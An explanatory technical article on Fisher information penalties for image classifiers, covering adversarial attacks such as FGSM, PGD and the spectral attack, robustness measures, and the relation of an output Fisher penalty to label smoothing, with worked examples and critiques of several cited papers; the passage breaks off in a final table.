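# Fisher information penalties for classifiers and their relation to label smoothing

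## Classifiers, adversarial examples, Fisher information and label smoothing

A Fisher information penalty is a term added to a classifier's training loss that grows as the predicted probabilities become more sensitive to some chosen quantity, such as the pixels of the input image. Researchers have mostly added such terms to try to make neural networks harder to fool with small, deliberate changes to the input. The name covers several penalties, and one of them acts much like label smoothing, an older and simpler practice of training on labels that are slightly less than certain.

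### From logits to a loss

Most of the classifiers at issue sort images. CIFAR-10, a standard test set in this field, consists of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes (aeroplane, cat, ship and so on). An image x is then a list of 3,072 numbers, one per pixel for each of three colour channels. The network computes from them K = 10 raw scores, the logits z₁, …, z_K, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

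pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With three classes, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same number to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between the logits. The classifier predicts the class with the largest pₖ, so it can be right whether it gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 or 0.999.

Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy. If q is the target distribution over classes, the cross-entropy is

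H(q, p) = −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ

An ordinary label is "one-hot", meaning that q is 1 for the correct class y and 0 for the rest, so the loss simplifies to −log p_y. The loss is 0.69 when the correct class has probability 0.5, 0.11 at 0.9 and 0.01 at 0.99. It keeps falling as confidence rises but never reaches zero. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) gives the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit zₖ as pₖ − qₖ, which no finite set of logits can make zero for a one-hot target. Training on such labels therefore always pushes the correct logit further above the others, though the push weakens as p_y approaches 1.

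A related quantity compares two distributions directly. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) from p to p′ is

KL(p‖p′) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / p′ₖ)

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise, and its value depends on their order. From (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5) it is 0.37, and in the other direction it is 0.51. Cross-entropy is the KL divergence from the target to the prediction plus the entropy of the target, H(q) = −Σₖ qₖ log qₖ. That entropy does not depend on the network, so minimising cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence.

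A regulariser is a penalty added to the loss so that training optimises for something besides fitting the labels. The total loss becomes L + μR, where L is the original loss, R is the penalty and μ sets the penalty's strength. In weight decay, the most familiar case, R is the sum of the squared weights, so training favours small weights. In a Fisher penalty, R measures the size of a Fisher information matrix.

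### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used optimisation to alter images almost imperceptibly until a network misclassified them, and called the altered images "adversarial examples". *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) gives a more formal definition, which starts with a set of allowed changes small enough that the true label should stay the same. A change δ from that set is a successful attack on an input x if the classifier misclassifies x + δ.

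The allowed set is nearly always a ball of some radius ε around zero, and the meaning of ε depends on the norm used to measure size. The l2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image, so a limit on it lets an attacker alter every pixel at once, each by at most ε. On CIFAR-10 the usual l∞ limit is 8/255. Each colour value is stored as an 8-bit integer from 0 to 255, so once the values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, one step of brightness is 1/255. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that an 8-bit file discards any finer detail than this. A limit of 8/255 allows eight steps up or down, about 3 per cent of the full range. Some papers write the same limit as ε = 8.

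The usual l2 limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which allows different changes from the l∞ limit of 8/255. Changing all 3,072 numbers in an image by 8/255 gives an l2 length of about 1.7, well over the l2 limit. Changing one colour value by half its range is allowed under the l2 limit but far exceeds the l∞ limit. A robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without its norm and radius. Most of the literature uses the l∞ setting. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 defended CIFAR-10 models on the public RobustBench leaderboard at the l∞ limit and 20 at the l2 limit.

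Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right under every allowed change. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of realistic size, so researchers report accuracy under particular attacks. Croce and colleagues stress that this is only an upper bound, since an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. Some papers instead report the fooling ratio, which is the share of originally correct images that an attack turns into errors. A classifier with 90 per cent clean accuracy and a fooling ratio of 40 per cent has a robust accuracy of 54 per cent against that attack.

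The simplest attack in common use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which tells for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and then moves every value by the full ε in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

If the loss were a linear function of the input, this would be the worst possible change within the l∞ limit. They also use linearity to explain why the method works so well on real networks. Each pixel changes by at most ε, but the effects on a weighted sum add up across pixels, so in an image with thousands of numbers, many tiny changes produce a large shift in the sum. Real networks are only roughly linear, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, note that the method is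 designed for speed and doesn't try to find the smallest harmful change.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. The attacker starts from a random point within the limit, takes a small signed step, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + s · sign(∇ₓL))

Here s is the step size, and Π pulls the result back into the allowed region. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used seven steps of size 2 with a limit of 8 for their CIFAR-10 training, enough to reach the edge of the allowed region and then move along it. Their defence, adversarial training, attacks each training image in this way and trains the network on the result. It is the benchmark for other defences.

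Both attacks need a useful gradient, so a classifier can look robust merely because its gradient is not useful, a problem called gradient masking. Very confident networks can cause this. When p_y is almost exactly 1, the derivative pₖ − qₖ is almost exactly zero for every class. The sign operation discards the size of a gradient, so a tiny gradient still works, but one that the computer has rounded to zero has no sign. AutoAttack, the evaluation that Croce and colleagues adopted for their leaderboard, guards against some of this by running four attacks in sequence, each on the images for which the earlier attacks failed. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, and one of these uses a loss that stays the same when all the logits are rescaled. The third looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the classifier's answer, and the fourth uses no gradients.

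### Fisher information

Fisher information, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, measures how much information one observation from a distribution provides about an unknown parameter θ of that distribution. It is defined using the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observation. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to θ varies with the observation. Over the model's own distribution, this derivative has mean zero, and its variance is the Fisher information.

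A coin shows the calculation in full. Let it land heads with probability p. Heads has log-likelihood log p, with derivative 1/p. Tails has log(1−p), with derivative −1/(1−p). The average is p · (1/p) − (1−p) · 1/(1−p) = 0, so the variance is just the average square:

p · (1/p²) + (1−p) · 1/(1−p)² = 1/p + 1/(1−p) = 1/(p(1−p))

The Fisher information is 4 for a fair coin and about 101 for a coin that lands heads one time in a hundred. It is lowest at p = 1/2 and grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1, because a small change in p is easier to detect near the ends. Moving p from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the expected number of heads by only 2%, whereas moving p from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles that number.

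With several parameters the variance becomes a matrix. Martin and Elster (2019), in *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information*, write it as

F = E[∇ log p(y|θ) · ∇ log p(y|θ)ᵀ]

and recall the property that makes it attractive for robustness. If one shifts the parameters by a small vector v, the KL divergence between the old distribution and the new one is approximately ½ vᵀFv. For the fair coin and a shift of 0.1, the formula gives 0.0200 and the exact divergence is 0.0204. So F says how far the distribution moves, for a small step, in any direction one likes. Its largest eigenvalue gives the sensitivity in the worst direction, and its trace, the sum of the eigenvalues, is never smaller than that because no eigenvalue is negative.

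For a classifier, the "observation" is the label, and the average E runs over labels weighted by the model's own softmax output p, so the true label plays no part. Researchers use the name Fisher information for several choices of θ. Martin and Elster take θ to be the network's weights, which is closest to the original statistical definition, and note that other researchers use the input instead. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue*, start from the input but end up penalising a matrix obtained by differentiating with respect to the softmax output.

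The choice decides what a penalty does, as the smallest possible classifier already makes plain. Suppose there are two classes, one input number x and one weight w, and the classifier gives the first class the probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−wx)). It is a coin whose bias depends on the input. The chain rule turns the coin's information into three expressions:

| Differentiate with respect to | Fisher information |
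|---|---|
| the softmax output p | 1/(p(1−p)) |
| the input x | w² p(1−p) |
| the weight w | x² p(1−p) |

Penalising the output version pulls p towards 1/2, away from confident answers. Training can lower the input version by shrinking w, which makes the prediction respond less to x. It can also lower it by driving p towards 0 or 1, where the softmax saturates (its derivatives almost vanish), which is the opposite of what the output penalty encourages. In the weight version, x is data that training cannot alter, so training can lower the penalty only through p. In a deep network, the weights affect one another's derivatives, so p is not literally the only route, but the input and weight penalties can still encourage the confidence that the output penalty discourages. A claim that "a Fisher penalty" helps or hurts robustness is therefore incomplete if it leaves out which of the three versions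 is meant.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the target and leaves the form of the loss alone. In place of the one-hot label, the network trains on

(1−α) × one-hot label + α/K for every class

where α, between 0 and 1, is the strength. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the correct class gets 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91 and each of the nine others gets 0.01. The correct class receives a share of the spread-out part too, which is why its target is 0.91 and not 0.90.

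Label smoothing comes from Szegedy and colleagues' paper on the Inception image-recognition network, usually cited by its conference date, 2016. They worked with 1,000 classes and also used α = 0.1. They wanted to make the network less confident, but not because of adversarial examples. They worried that a network that learns to put full probability on every training label may not generalise, and that ever-widening gaps between the logits, combined with a bounded gradient, make it slow to adapt.

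Smoothing achieves this by giving the loss a minimum that the network can reach. In the ten-class example, the best prediction is p = (0.91, 0.01, …, 0.01), which requires the correct logit to exceed the others by log 91, or about 4.5. Widening the gap further raises the loss, whereas with a one-hot label the loss would keep falling.

The same change can be read as a regulariser. Writing u for the uniform distribution, 1/K on every class, Szegedy and colleagues split the smoothed loss into two parts:

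(1−α) H(q, p) + α H(u, p)

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy, slightly scaled down. The second equals KL(u‖p) plus the constant log K, so it is smallest when the prediction is uniform and grows without limit as the predicted probability of any class approaches zero. Its weight relative to the first is α/(1−α), or one ninth at α = 0.1. The second term does not include the input explicitly or measure how the prediction changes with the input.

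## How the input Fisher information bounds changes in prediction and loss

The input Fisher information does measure how the prediction changes with the input. For an image of d numbers and a classifier with K classes, it is the d × d matrix

G = Σₖ pₖ ∇log pₖ ∇log pₖᵀ

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the input. Every image has its own G. A small G means that the predicted probabilities hardly respond to a small enough change in the image. An adversary needs something different, a nearby image that the classifier gets wrong, and such an image can exist even where G is tiny.

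### The expansion of the KL divergence

With the image x as the parameter and δ as a small shift, the approximation of the KL divergence by Fisher information becomes

KL(p(x)‖p(x+δ)) ≈ ½ δᵀGδ

To derive this, start from the definition of the divergence,

KL(p(x)‖p(x+δ)) = Σₖ pₖ(x) [log pₖ(x) − log pₖ(x+δ)]

and expand the last logarithm to second order:

log pₖ(x+δ) ≈ log pₖ + δᵀ∇log pₖ + ½ δᵀ(∇²log pₖ)δ

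The first-order terms cancel. Since pₖ∇log pₖ = ∇pₖ, their sum over the classes is the gradient of Σₖ pₖ, which always equals 1. For the second-order terms, use

∇²log pₖ = ∇²pₖ/pₖ − ∇log pₖ ∇log pₖᵀ

When we weight this by pₖ and sum, the first part becomes the second derivative of 1, which is again zero, and only −G remains. The minus sign in the divergence turns −G into G, which gives the result. Because there is no first-order term, halving δ cuts the divergence to about a quarter.

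The error in the approximation grows with the cube of δ, so it may matter for perturbations as large as those attackers use. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, bound the error by Md³ε³/6 under an l∞ limit of ε, where M is the largest third derivative of the divergence. For a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255, this bound is about 150,000 times M, which is too loose to be useful. They also measured errors between 0.00003 and 0.0017 on four CIFAR-10 networks at the same limit, and concluded that the error is negligible. However, they compared it with the largest eigenvalue of G rather than with the approximation itself, ½ δᵀGδ, so the approximation's relative accuracy is still unknown.

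### Two factors: the probabilities and the slopes

The chain rule splits G into a part that depends only on the probabilities and a part that depends on the network's slopes. The log-probability of class k is zₖ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and its gradient is

∇log pₖ = ∇zₖ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ

This is the gradient of one logit minus the average gradient of all the logits, weighted by p. G is therefore a covariance matrix, the spread of the logit gradients around their average when class k has probability pₖ. Let J be the Jacobian, the K × d matrix whose rows are the logit gradients. Then

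G = JᵀBJ, with B = diag(p) − ppᵀ

The K × K matrix B has pₖ(1−pₖ) on its diagonal and −pⱼpₖ everywhere else. As in the two-class example, training can shrink G by reducing the slopes in J or by shrinking B. B goes to zero as one class's probability approaches 1, however steep the logits are.

Each row of B sums to zero, so G has at most K − 1 positive eigenvalues. On CIFAR-10, that is at most nine in an input space of 3,072 dimensions. Moving the input along the remaining eigenvectors does not change the prediction, to this order of approximation.

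### The worst small change and the spectral attack

Suppose an attacker may choose any δ of l2 length ε and wants to move the prediction as far as possible. Write δ as a combination of the eigenvectors of G, with coefficients cᵢ whose squares sum to ε². Then

δᵀGδ = Σᵢ λᵢcᵢ²

which is ε² times a weighted average of the eigenvalues. It is largest when all the weight falls on the largest eigenvalue, so the worst small change lies along the top eigenvector and moves the prediction by a divergence of about ½ λ_max ε². Random Gaussian noise with variance σ² per pixel value gives ½ σ² tr(G) on average, the quantity behind noise-consistency training. The top eigenvector is the worst direction only for the l2 norm. Under an l∞ limit the maximiser is in general a different vector.

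Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, turned this into the one-step spectral attack. They never build G, which for a large photograph would have billions of entries. They compute the gradient g_y of −log p_y for each class y, start from a random unit vector η, and repeat the update

η ← Σ_y p_y (g_yᵀη) g_y

rescaling η to length 1 each time, until it settles on the top eigenvector. An eigenvector fixes a line and not a direction along it: δ and −δ give the same divergence to second order, though one may lower the loss. So the attacker tries η and flips its sign if the loss on the true label does not rise. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they estimated the sum from random labels drawn with the model's probabilities. That cut the computing time from about 48 seconds to 3.

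They compared the attack with a single step along the ordinary loss gradient and searched for the smallest l2 change that fooled each network. The MNIST dataset in the table consists of handwritten digits.

| Data | Gradient step: mean smallest change | Fooling ratio | Spectral attack: mean smallest change | Fooling ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.11 | 94.98% | 1.80 | 95.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.11 | 95.21% | 1.06 | 97.85% |
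| ImageNet | 0.48 | 100% | 0.47 | 100% |

The spectral attack does better on every data set, but the difference in perturbation size is large only on MNIST. The factorisation suggests why the difference is small elsewhere. With two classes, G has a single non-zero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector is parallel to the loss gradient, so the two attacks coincide. With more classes, they still nearly coincide whenever the network is confident and only one other class has much of the remaining probability.

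The spectral attack also worked against two MNIST networks that Zhao and colleagues had adversarially trained on single-step gradient attacks. At ε = 2, it fooled both networks on every image when it used their own gradients. On average, examples made on ordinary networks fooled the adversarially trained ones 22.5 per cent of the time, and examples made on the adversarially trained networks fooled the ordinary ones 80.5 per cent of the time. Zhao and colleagues had no firm explanation for the asymmetry.

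Their most relevant result on G as a measure of robustness comes from 800 random images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The smallest change that fooled the network fell roughly linearly as the logarithm of G's largest eigenvalue rose, so G helps identify which images are easy to attack. But this result compares images with the trained network held fixed, and a penalty changes the network, so it doesn't show that penalizing G would make a network more robust.

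### Curvature of the loss

The KL divergence compares two predictions and ignores the label, whereas an attacker usually tries to raise the loss on the true label. The two are closely related through the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is p − q, so its gradient with respect to the input is Jᵀ(p − q). Differentiating once more with the product rule gives two terms. The change in p contributes JᵀBJ, which is G, and the change in J contributes the second derivatives of the logits:

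H = G + Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ) ∇²zₖ

The extra term disappears when a network's logits are piecewise linear in the input. This is true of many image classifiers, which combine linear layers with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The second derivatives of their logits are zero except at the kinks between linear pieces, and the kinks take up no volume, so H = G almost everywhere. For any network, the term also disappears when H is averaged over labels drawn from the model's own probabilities, because the average of q is then p.

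*Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis, 2021) states in Proposition 1 that H = G for cross-entropy, without assuming either condition. The proof starts from a formula for the Hessian, cited from an earlier paper, that already lacks the second term, and then shows only that G = JᵀBJ.

A classifier with one input x and two classes, whose first logit exceeds the second by x², refutes the general claim. At x = 0 both classes have probability 1/2 and the slope of the logit difference is zero, so G = 0. If the first class is the true one, the loss is log(1 + exp(−x²)), and its second derivative at zero is −1. H therefore has a negative eigenvalue, which G never can. If the second class is true, the second derivative is +1, so the average over the model's own labels is zero, which equals G.

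The extra term need not become negligible relative to B as the network fits its labels. As p_y approaches 1, pₖ − qₖ becomes small, but both the extra term and B shrink in proportion to 1 − p_y.

The main experiments in that paper use ResNet-18, a ReLU network, for which the proposition holds almost everywhere. However, the proposition is of limited use for changes of realistic size. A ReLU network can approximate a curved function arbitrarily closely with many short linear pieces. H equals G on each piece, but over a step that crosses many pieces, the loss bends as it would for the curved function. The Hessian at a single point does not capture the bending that comes from the kinks between pieces.

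Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis use the proposition to motivate a bound on the change in loss:

|L(x+δ) − L(x)| ≤ ‖δ‖‖∇L‖ + ½ λ_max(H)‖δ‖² + smaller terms

Their proof assumes that H has no negative eigenvalues. The bound fails in the one-input example, where the gradient is zero and λ_max(H) = −1, because the right-hand side is negative to second order while the left-hand side is an absolute value. Replacing λ_max(H) with the largest eigenvalue in absolute size repairs the bound. They also derive a probability bound for Gaussian noise, but it includes a factor of 2ᵈ. For CIFAR-10 images with a noise level of 0.1 and a largest eigenvalue of 1, the probability bound is below 1 only for changes in log-probability above about 130,000, so it is uninformative for changes of practical interest.

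G does limit the gradient in the first term. One of the terms that make up G is p_y∇log p_y∇log p_yᵀ, and none of the others can reduce the largest eigenvalue, so

‖∇L‖ ≤ √(λ_max(G)/p_y)

A small G therefore keeps the loss nearly flat around an image that the network classifies correctly with reasonable confidence. When the network is confidently wrong, p_y is close to zero, so the bound allows a steep loss even if G is tiny.

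### Bounds on the largest eigenvalue

Computing λ_max takes repeated passes through the network, so a simpler upper bound is attractive. The trace is one, and because G has at most K − 1 positive eigenvalues, it is never more than K − 1 times too large:

λ_max(G) ≤ tr(G) ≤ (K − 1) λ_max(G)

On CIFAR-10, the trace can be up to nine times the largest eigenvalue, which measures sensitivity in the worst direction. Penalizing the trace still controls this eigenvalue, but it also reduces sensitivity in directions that matter less.

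The other bound uses the Jacobian. Write ‖J‖ for its spectral norm, the most by which J can stretch a vector. From G = JᵀBJ it follows that

λ_max(G) ≤ λ_max(B) ‖J‖²

A standard result, Gershgorin's theorem, limits B. Each eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix lies no further from some diagonal entry than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. For B both numbers are pₖ(1−pₖ), so its largest eigenvalue is at most 2 maxₖ pₖ(1−pₖ), which never exceeds ½. Hence

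λ_max(G) ≤ ½ ‖J‖²

B reaches ½ when two classes each have probability ½. A uniform prediction over ten classes gives 0.1, so by this measure a prediction split evenly between two classes is more sensitive than a uniform one over all ten.

Theorem 3 in the main text of Zhang and colleagues gives a bound half as large, maxₖ pₖ(1−pₖ)‖J‖², but a two-class example shows that this is too small. Suppose the logits are 2x and −2x, so their difference has slope 4, and consider a point where the first class has probability 0.9. Then G = 0.9 × 0.1 × 4² = 1.44, while ‖J‖² = 2² + 2² = 8 and the stated bound is 0.09 × 8 = 0.72. The version they prove in their appendix includes a factor of 2 that the main text evidently dropped, and it gives exactly 1.44.

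Writing the same classifier with logits 4x and 0 changes ‖J‖² to 16, and the faulty bound then happens to hold. The probabilities and G are the same in both versions because they depend only on differences between logits. A penalty on ‖J‖ therefore changes with the choice of logits, unlike a penalty on G.

### The largest eigenvalue as a robustness measure

Zhang and colleagues propose λ_max(G), averaged over a set of images, as a measure of robustness that does not depend on the choice of attack. They also average 1/λ_max(G), so that a higher value means a more robust classifier.

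They use the Jacobian bound to derive a theoretical ranking of four architectures by robustness. The norm of J is at most the product of the layers' norms, which differs between designs. VGG16 is a plain stack of layers, while ResNet18 adds shortcuts around its layers. DenseNet121 feeds each layer in a block the outputs of all earlier layers in that block, and ViT-B-16 is a vision transformer. The ranking from least to most robust is DenseNet121, VGG16, ResNet18, ViT-B-16. The argument is weak because the products depend on the trained weights and because a larger upper bound does not imply a larger norm.

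Their main CIFAR-10 comparison tests the measure on networks they trained against the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which uses optimisation to look for small harmful changes. The final column comes from a separate CIFAR-10 comparison in the same paper.

| Network | Average λ_max(G) | CW fooling ratio | PGD fooling ratio | Average 1/λ_max(G) | The same, separate comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
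| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 54.55% | 94.81% | 5.16 | 1.40 |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 22.97% | 89.19% | 124.61 | 9.61 |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 39.39% | 96.97% | 77.36 | 11.44 |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 14.29% | 55.95% | 97,685.6 | 1.04 |

VGG16 is the most robust model by every measure in the main comparison, but the second least robust in the theory. In the separate comparison it ranks last. The main comparison supports little of the theoretical trend beyond DenseNet121's low position, though Zhang and colleagues describe the trend as largely consistent with the experiments. Even DenseNet121's position does not hold under PGD, which fools the vision transformer most often even though the transformer's average eigenvalue is the second smallest.

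The figure of 97,685.6 for VGG16 also shows a problem with averaging reciprocals. The average eigenvalue for that network is 0.09, and its reciprocal is only 11. A few images on which the softmax has saturated must account for nearly all of the difference. In a sample of 500, one image with an eigenvalue of 0.00000002 would be enough to raise the average to 100,000. The paper reports a similarly large value, 24,510.91, for ResNet18 on MNIST. It attributes this to the network's very certain output and treats MNIST as an outlier.

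Another experiment compares a ResNet18 before and after training against the CW attack. The average eigenvalue fell by 66 per cent, from 2.38 to 0.82, and the CW fooling ratio fell by 68 per cent, to 29.6. However, the PGD attack still fooled the trained network on 86.67 per cent of images. Zhang and colleagues discount this result because they had trained the network against a different attack. But a measure presented as independent of the attack should also reflect the network's vulnerability to PGD, and here it tracked the attack used in training.

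A larger average eigenvalue also does not reliably go with a higher fooling ratio across data sets. For ResNet18, the average eigenvalue was 5.95 on chest X-rays, 1.11 on ImageNet and 0.73 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The CW attack fooled the network on 37, 95 and 62 per cent of images respectively, so the X-ray classifier had the largest eigenvalue but the lowest fooling ratio. The paper lists dependence on the data among the method's limitations.

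The measure is also slow to compute. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, it took about three times as long as the 20-step PGD attack. A version that needs only the model's outputs probes random directions and was faster on that network, but in a space of many thousand dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular to the top eigenvector. This version still ranked X-rays above CIFAR-100, but it gave values of 0.0056 and 0.0032 instead of 5.95 and 0.73.

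### Rescaling the logits

A logistic classifier shows the difficulty in isolation. It is the earlier two-class example with a weight vector w in place of the single weight, so the only non-zero eigenvalue of G is p(1−p)‖w‖². If ‖w‖ = 4 and the classifier gives an image probability 0.9, the eigenvalue is 0.09 × 16 = 1.44. The logit difference is log 9, about 2.2. It reaches zero at the decision boundary, which is therefore at an l2 distance of 2.2/4 = 0.55 from the image.

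Multiplying both logits by a positive constant changes the eigenvalue a great deal, but every image keeps its predicted class. The distance to the boundary also stays the same, because the weight vector and the logit difference scale by the same factor. The last two columns compare ½ δᵀGδ with the exact divergence for the step that just reaches the boundary.

| Logits multiplied by | p | Eigenvalue of G | Distance to boundary | Estimated KL at boundary | Exact KL at boundary |
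|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.555 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.44 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.99998 | 0.007 | 0.55 | 0.001 | 0.69 |

Both rescaled classifiers have a much smaller G at the image than the original, which makes them look far more robust, but neither is. With the logits divided by ten, the approximation is accurate and the prediction moves very little on the way to the boundary, but it starts at 0.555, so a small change is enough to flip the answer. With the logits multiplied by five, the prediction changes a lot on the way to the boundary, and the approximation at the image misses nearly all of that change. The eigenvalue in this case is 0.007 at the image and 100 at the boundary.

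Saturation, the second case, is a bigger problem for a penalty. Dividing the logits raises the cross-entropy on a correctly classified image, so the ordinary loss discourages it. Multiplying them by five lowers the cross-entropy from 0.105 to 0.00002 and also lowers the eigenvalue. On correctly classified training images, the network can therefore reduce both the loss and the penalty without moving the decision boundary, which at the extreme results in gradient masking. The logistic classifier shows that a small G at a confident prediction need not indicate a stable, robust region, although Zhang and colleagues interpret it as a sign of one.

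Real networks also become more sensitive on the way to the boundary. Zhao and colleagues moved images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet along the adversarial direction and found that the largest eigenvalue rose with the size of the change. One response is to recompute G along the way. In *The Myth of Robust Classes*, De and Säfken define an image's margin as the shortest Fisher–Rao distance to any image with a different predicted class. This distance is the length of a path, measured by G at each point. They approximate the margin by stepping towards each rival class in turn. However, their reported numbers, such as averages of 42 for cats and 163 for aeroplanes, are sums of changes in logit differences, and scaling up the logits directly inflates these sums. A true Fisher–Rao distance between two predictions cannot exceed π.

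In De and Säfken's experiment on a single pretrained CIFAR-10 classifier, paths aimed at one class often ended in another, most often truck. They suggest that a class may seem robust merely because the classifier assigns a large region of possible images to it, whether or not it has learned where the class ends.

If λ_max(G) is at most Λ at every point within l2 distance ε of the image, an attacker's change of length ε can move the prediction by a Fisher–Rao distance of at most ε√Λ. With two classes, the distance from p to ½ is arcsin(2p−1), which is 0.93 for p = 0.9. In the original logistic classifier the eigenvalue never exceeds 4, so no change shorter than 0.93/√4 = 0.46 can flip the answer, and the true distance is 0.55. Multiplying the logits by five raises Λ to 100 and reduces the guaranteed distance to 0.16, even though the eigenvalue at the image itself is only 0.007. The guarantee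 needs both a confident prediction and a limit on G throughout the neighbourhood, and a penalty evaluated only at the training images does not provide that limit.

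## Penalising the Fisher information of the softmax output

Shen and colleagues wanted to keep λ_max(G) small during training, so that no small change to an image could change the prediction much. Their penalty contains only the predicted probabilities. It does not measure how those probabilities change with the image, and it directly makes the classifier less confident.

### From the largest eigenvalue to a sum of reciprocals

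Their starting point was the spectral attack of Zhao and colleagues, whose paper shares three authors with theirs. If the attack succeeds because λ_max(G) is large, then training should make it small, and the obvious loss is

L + μ λ_max(G)

Shen and colleagues saw two obstacles: the size of G, and the lack of an explicit formula for its largest eigenvalue.

To get round the size, they replaced G with the output Fisher information, which has only K rows and K columns:

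G_out = Σₖ pₖ (∇ₚ log pₖ)(∇ₚ log pₖ)ᵀ

Here ∇ₚ is the gradient with respect to the K probabilities. Since log pₖ depends on pₖ alone, its gradient has a single non-zero entry, 1/pₖ. Class k therefore contributes pₖ × 1/pₖ² = 1/pₖ to the k-th place on the diagonal and nothing anywhere else:

G_out = diag(1/p₁, …, 1/p_K)

To get round the missing formula, they replaced the largest eigenvalue with the trace, which is never smaller. The loss they trained with is

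L + μ Σₖ 1/pₖ

This last replacement was unnecessary. G_out is diagonal, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries and the largest is 1/minₖ pₖ, although Shen and colleagues write that it has no explicit expression. A penalty on that eigenvalue would act only on the least likely class for each image, while a penalty on the trace acts on every unlikely class. Both penalties are smallest when the prediction is uniform.

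The definition of G_out also treats the K probabilities as if they could vary independently, although they must sum to 1. Counting only the directions that preserve the sum would multiply the trace by (K − 1)/K, which a slight change in μ would offset.

The penalty is severe near a confident prediction. Its derivative with respect to the logit zⱼ is

μ (pⱼ Σₖ 1/pₖ − 1/pⱼ)

Suppose there are ten classes and each wrong class has probability 0.001. At μ = 0.022, which Shen and colleagues used on MNIST, the derivative of the penalty with respect to each wrong logit is about −22, so minimising the penalty pushes those logits up. The corresponding derivative of the cross-entropy, pⱼ − qⱼ, never exceeds 1 in size. The loss as written is smallest when the correct class has a probability of about 0.30 and each of the others about 0.078, a much softer prediction than label smoothing with α = 0.1 produces.

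### The missing Jacobian

The replacement of G by G_out is the step that breaks the argument. The derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the input form the matrix BJ, so the chain rule gives

G = (BJ)ᵀ G_out (BJ)

Shen and colleagues derive this identity in their own notation and then penalise only the middle factor. The most one can infer from a small G_out is

λ_max(G) ≤ λ_max(G_out) ‖BJ‖²

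which limits G only if something else limits BJ. Nothing in their loss does so directly.

The penalty term Σₖ 1/pₖ can be the same for two classifiers with very different sensitivities to the input. Suppose the logit difference has slope 4 in one logistic classifier and slope 400 in another, with a constant added to each so that both give the same image a probability of 0.9. The penalty term is 11.1 for both, but the largest eigenvalue of G is 1.44 for the shallow classifier and 14,400 for the steep one. The distance from the image to the decision boundary is 0.55 for the shallow classifier and 0.0055 for the steep one.

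Lowering the penalty does not necessarily help either. Suppose training softens the shallow classifier's prediction from 0.9 to 0.6, which reduces the penalty term from 11.1 to 4.2. Doing this by changing the added constant keeps the slope at 4, raises the eigenvalue from 1.44 to 3.84 and moves the boundary closer, to a distance of 0.10. If training scales down both logits instead, the eigenvalue falls to 0.13 but the boundary stays where it was.

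The output penalty therefore brings predictions closer to a tie without explicitly limiting how fast an attacker can change them. It might still change a deep network in useful ways, since training adjusts millions of weights on thousands of images, but the derivation gives no reason to expect this. Shen and colleagues present the derivation as an advantage over label smoothing, whose effect on robustness they regard as unexplained, but because their own penalty omits the Jacobian, its effect on robustness is largely unexplained too.

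### The trace depends on the coordinates

Even as a description of the softmax output alone, the trace of G_out is somewhat arbitrary. The same prediction can be described by its logits instead of its probabilities, and with the logits as parameters the Fisher information is the matrix B. Its trace is

Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) = 1 − Σₖ pₖ²

Three predictions over three classes show how the two descriptions compare:

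| Prediction | Trace in probabilities | Trace in logits | Largest eigenvalue in probabilities | Largest eigenvalue in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 41.1 | 0.185 | 20 | 0.135 |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 11.7 | 0.56 | 5 | 0.36 |
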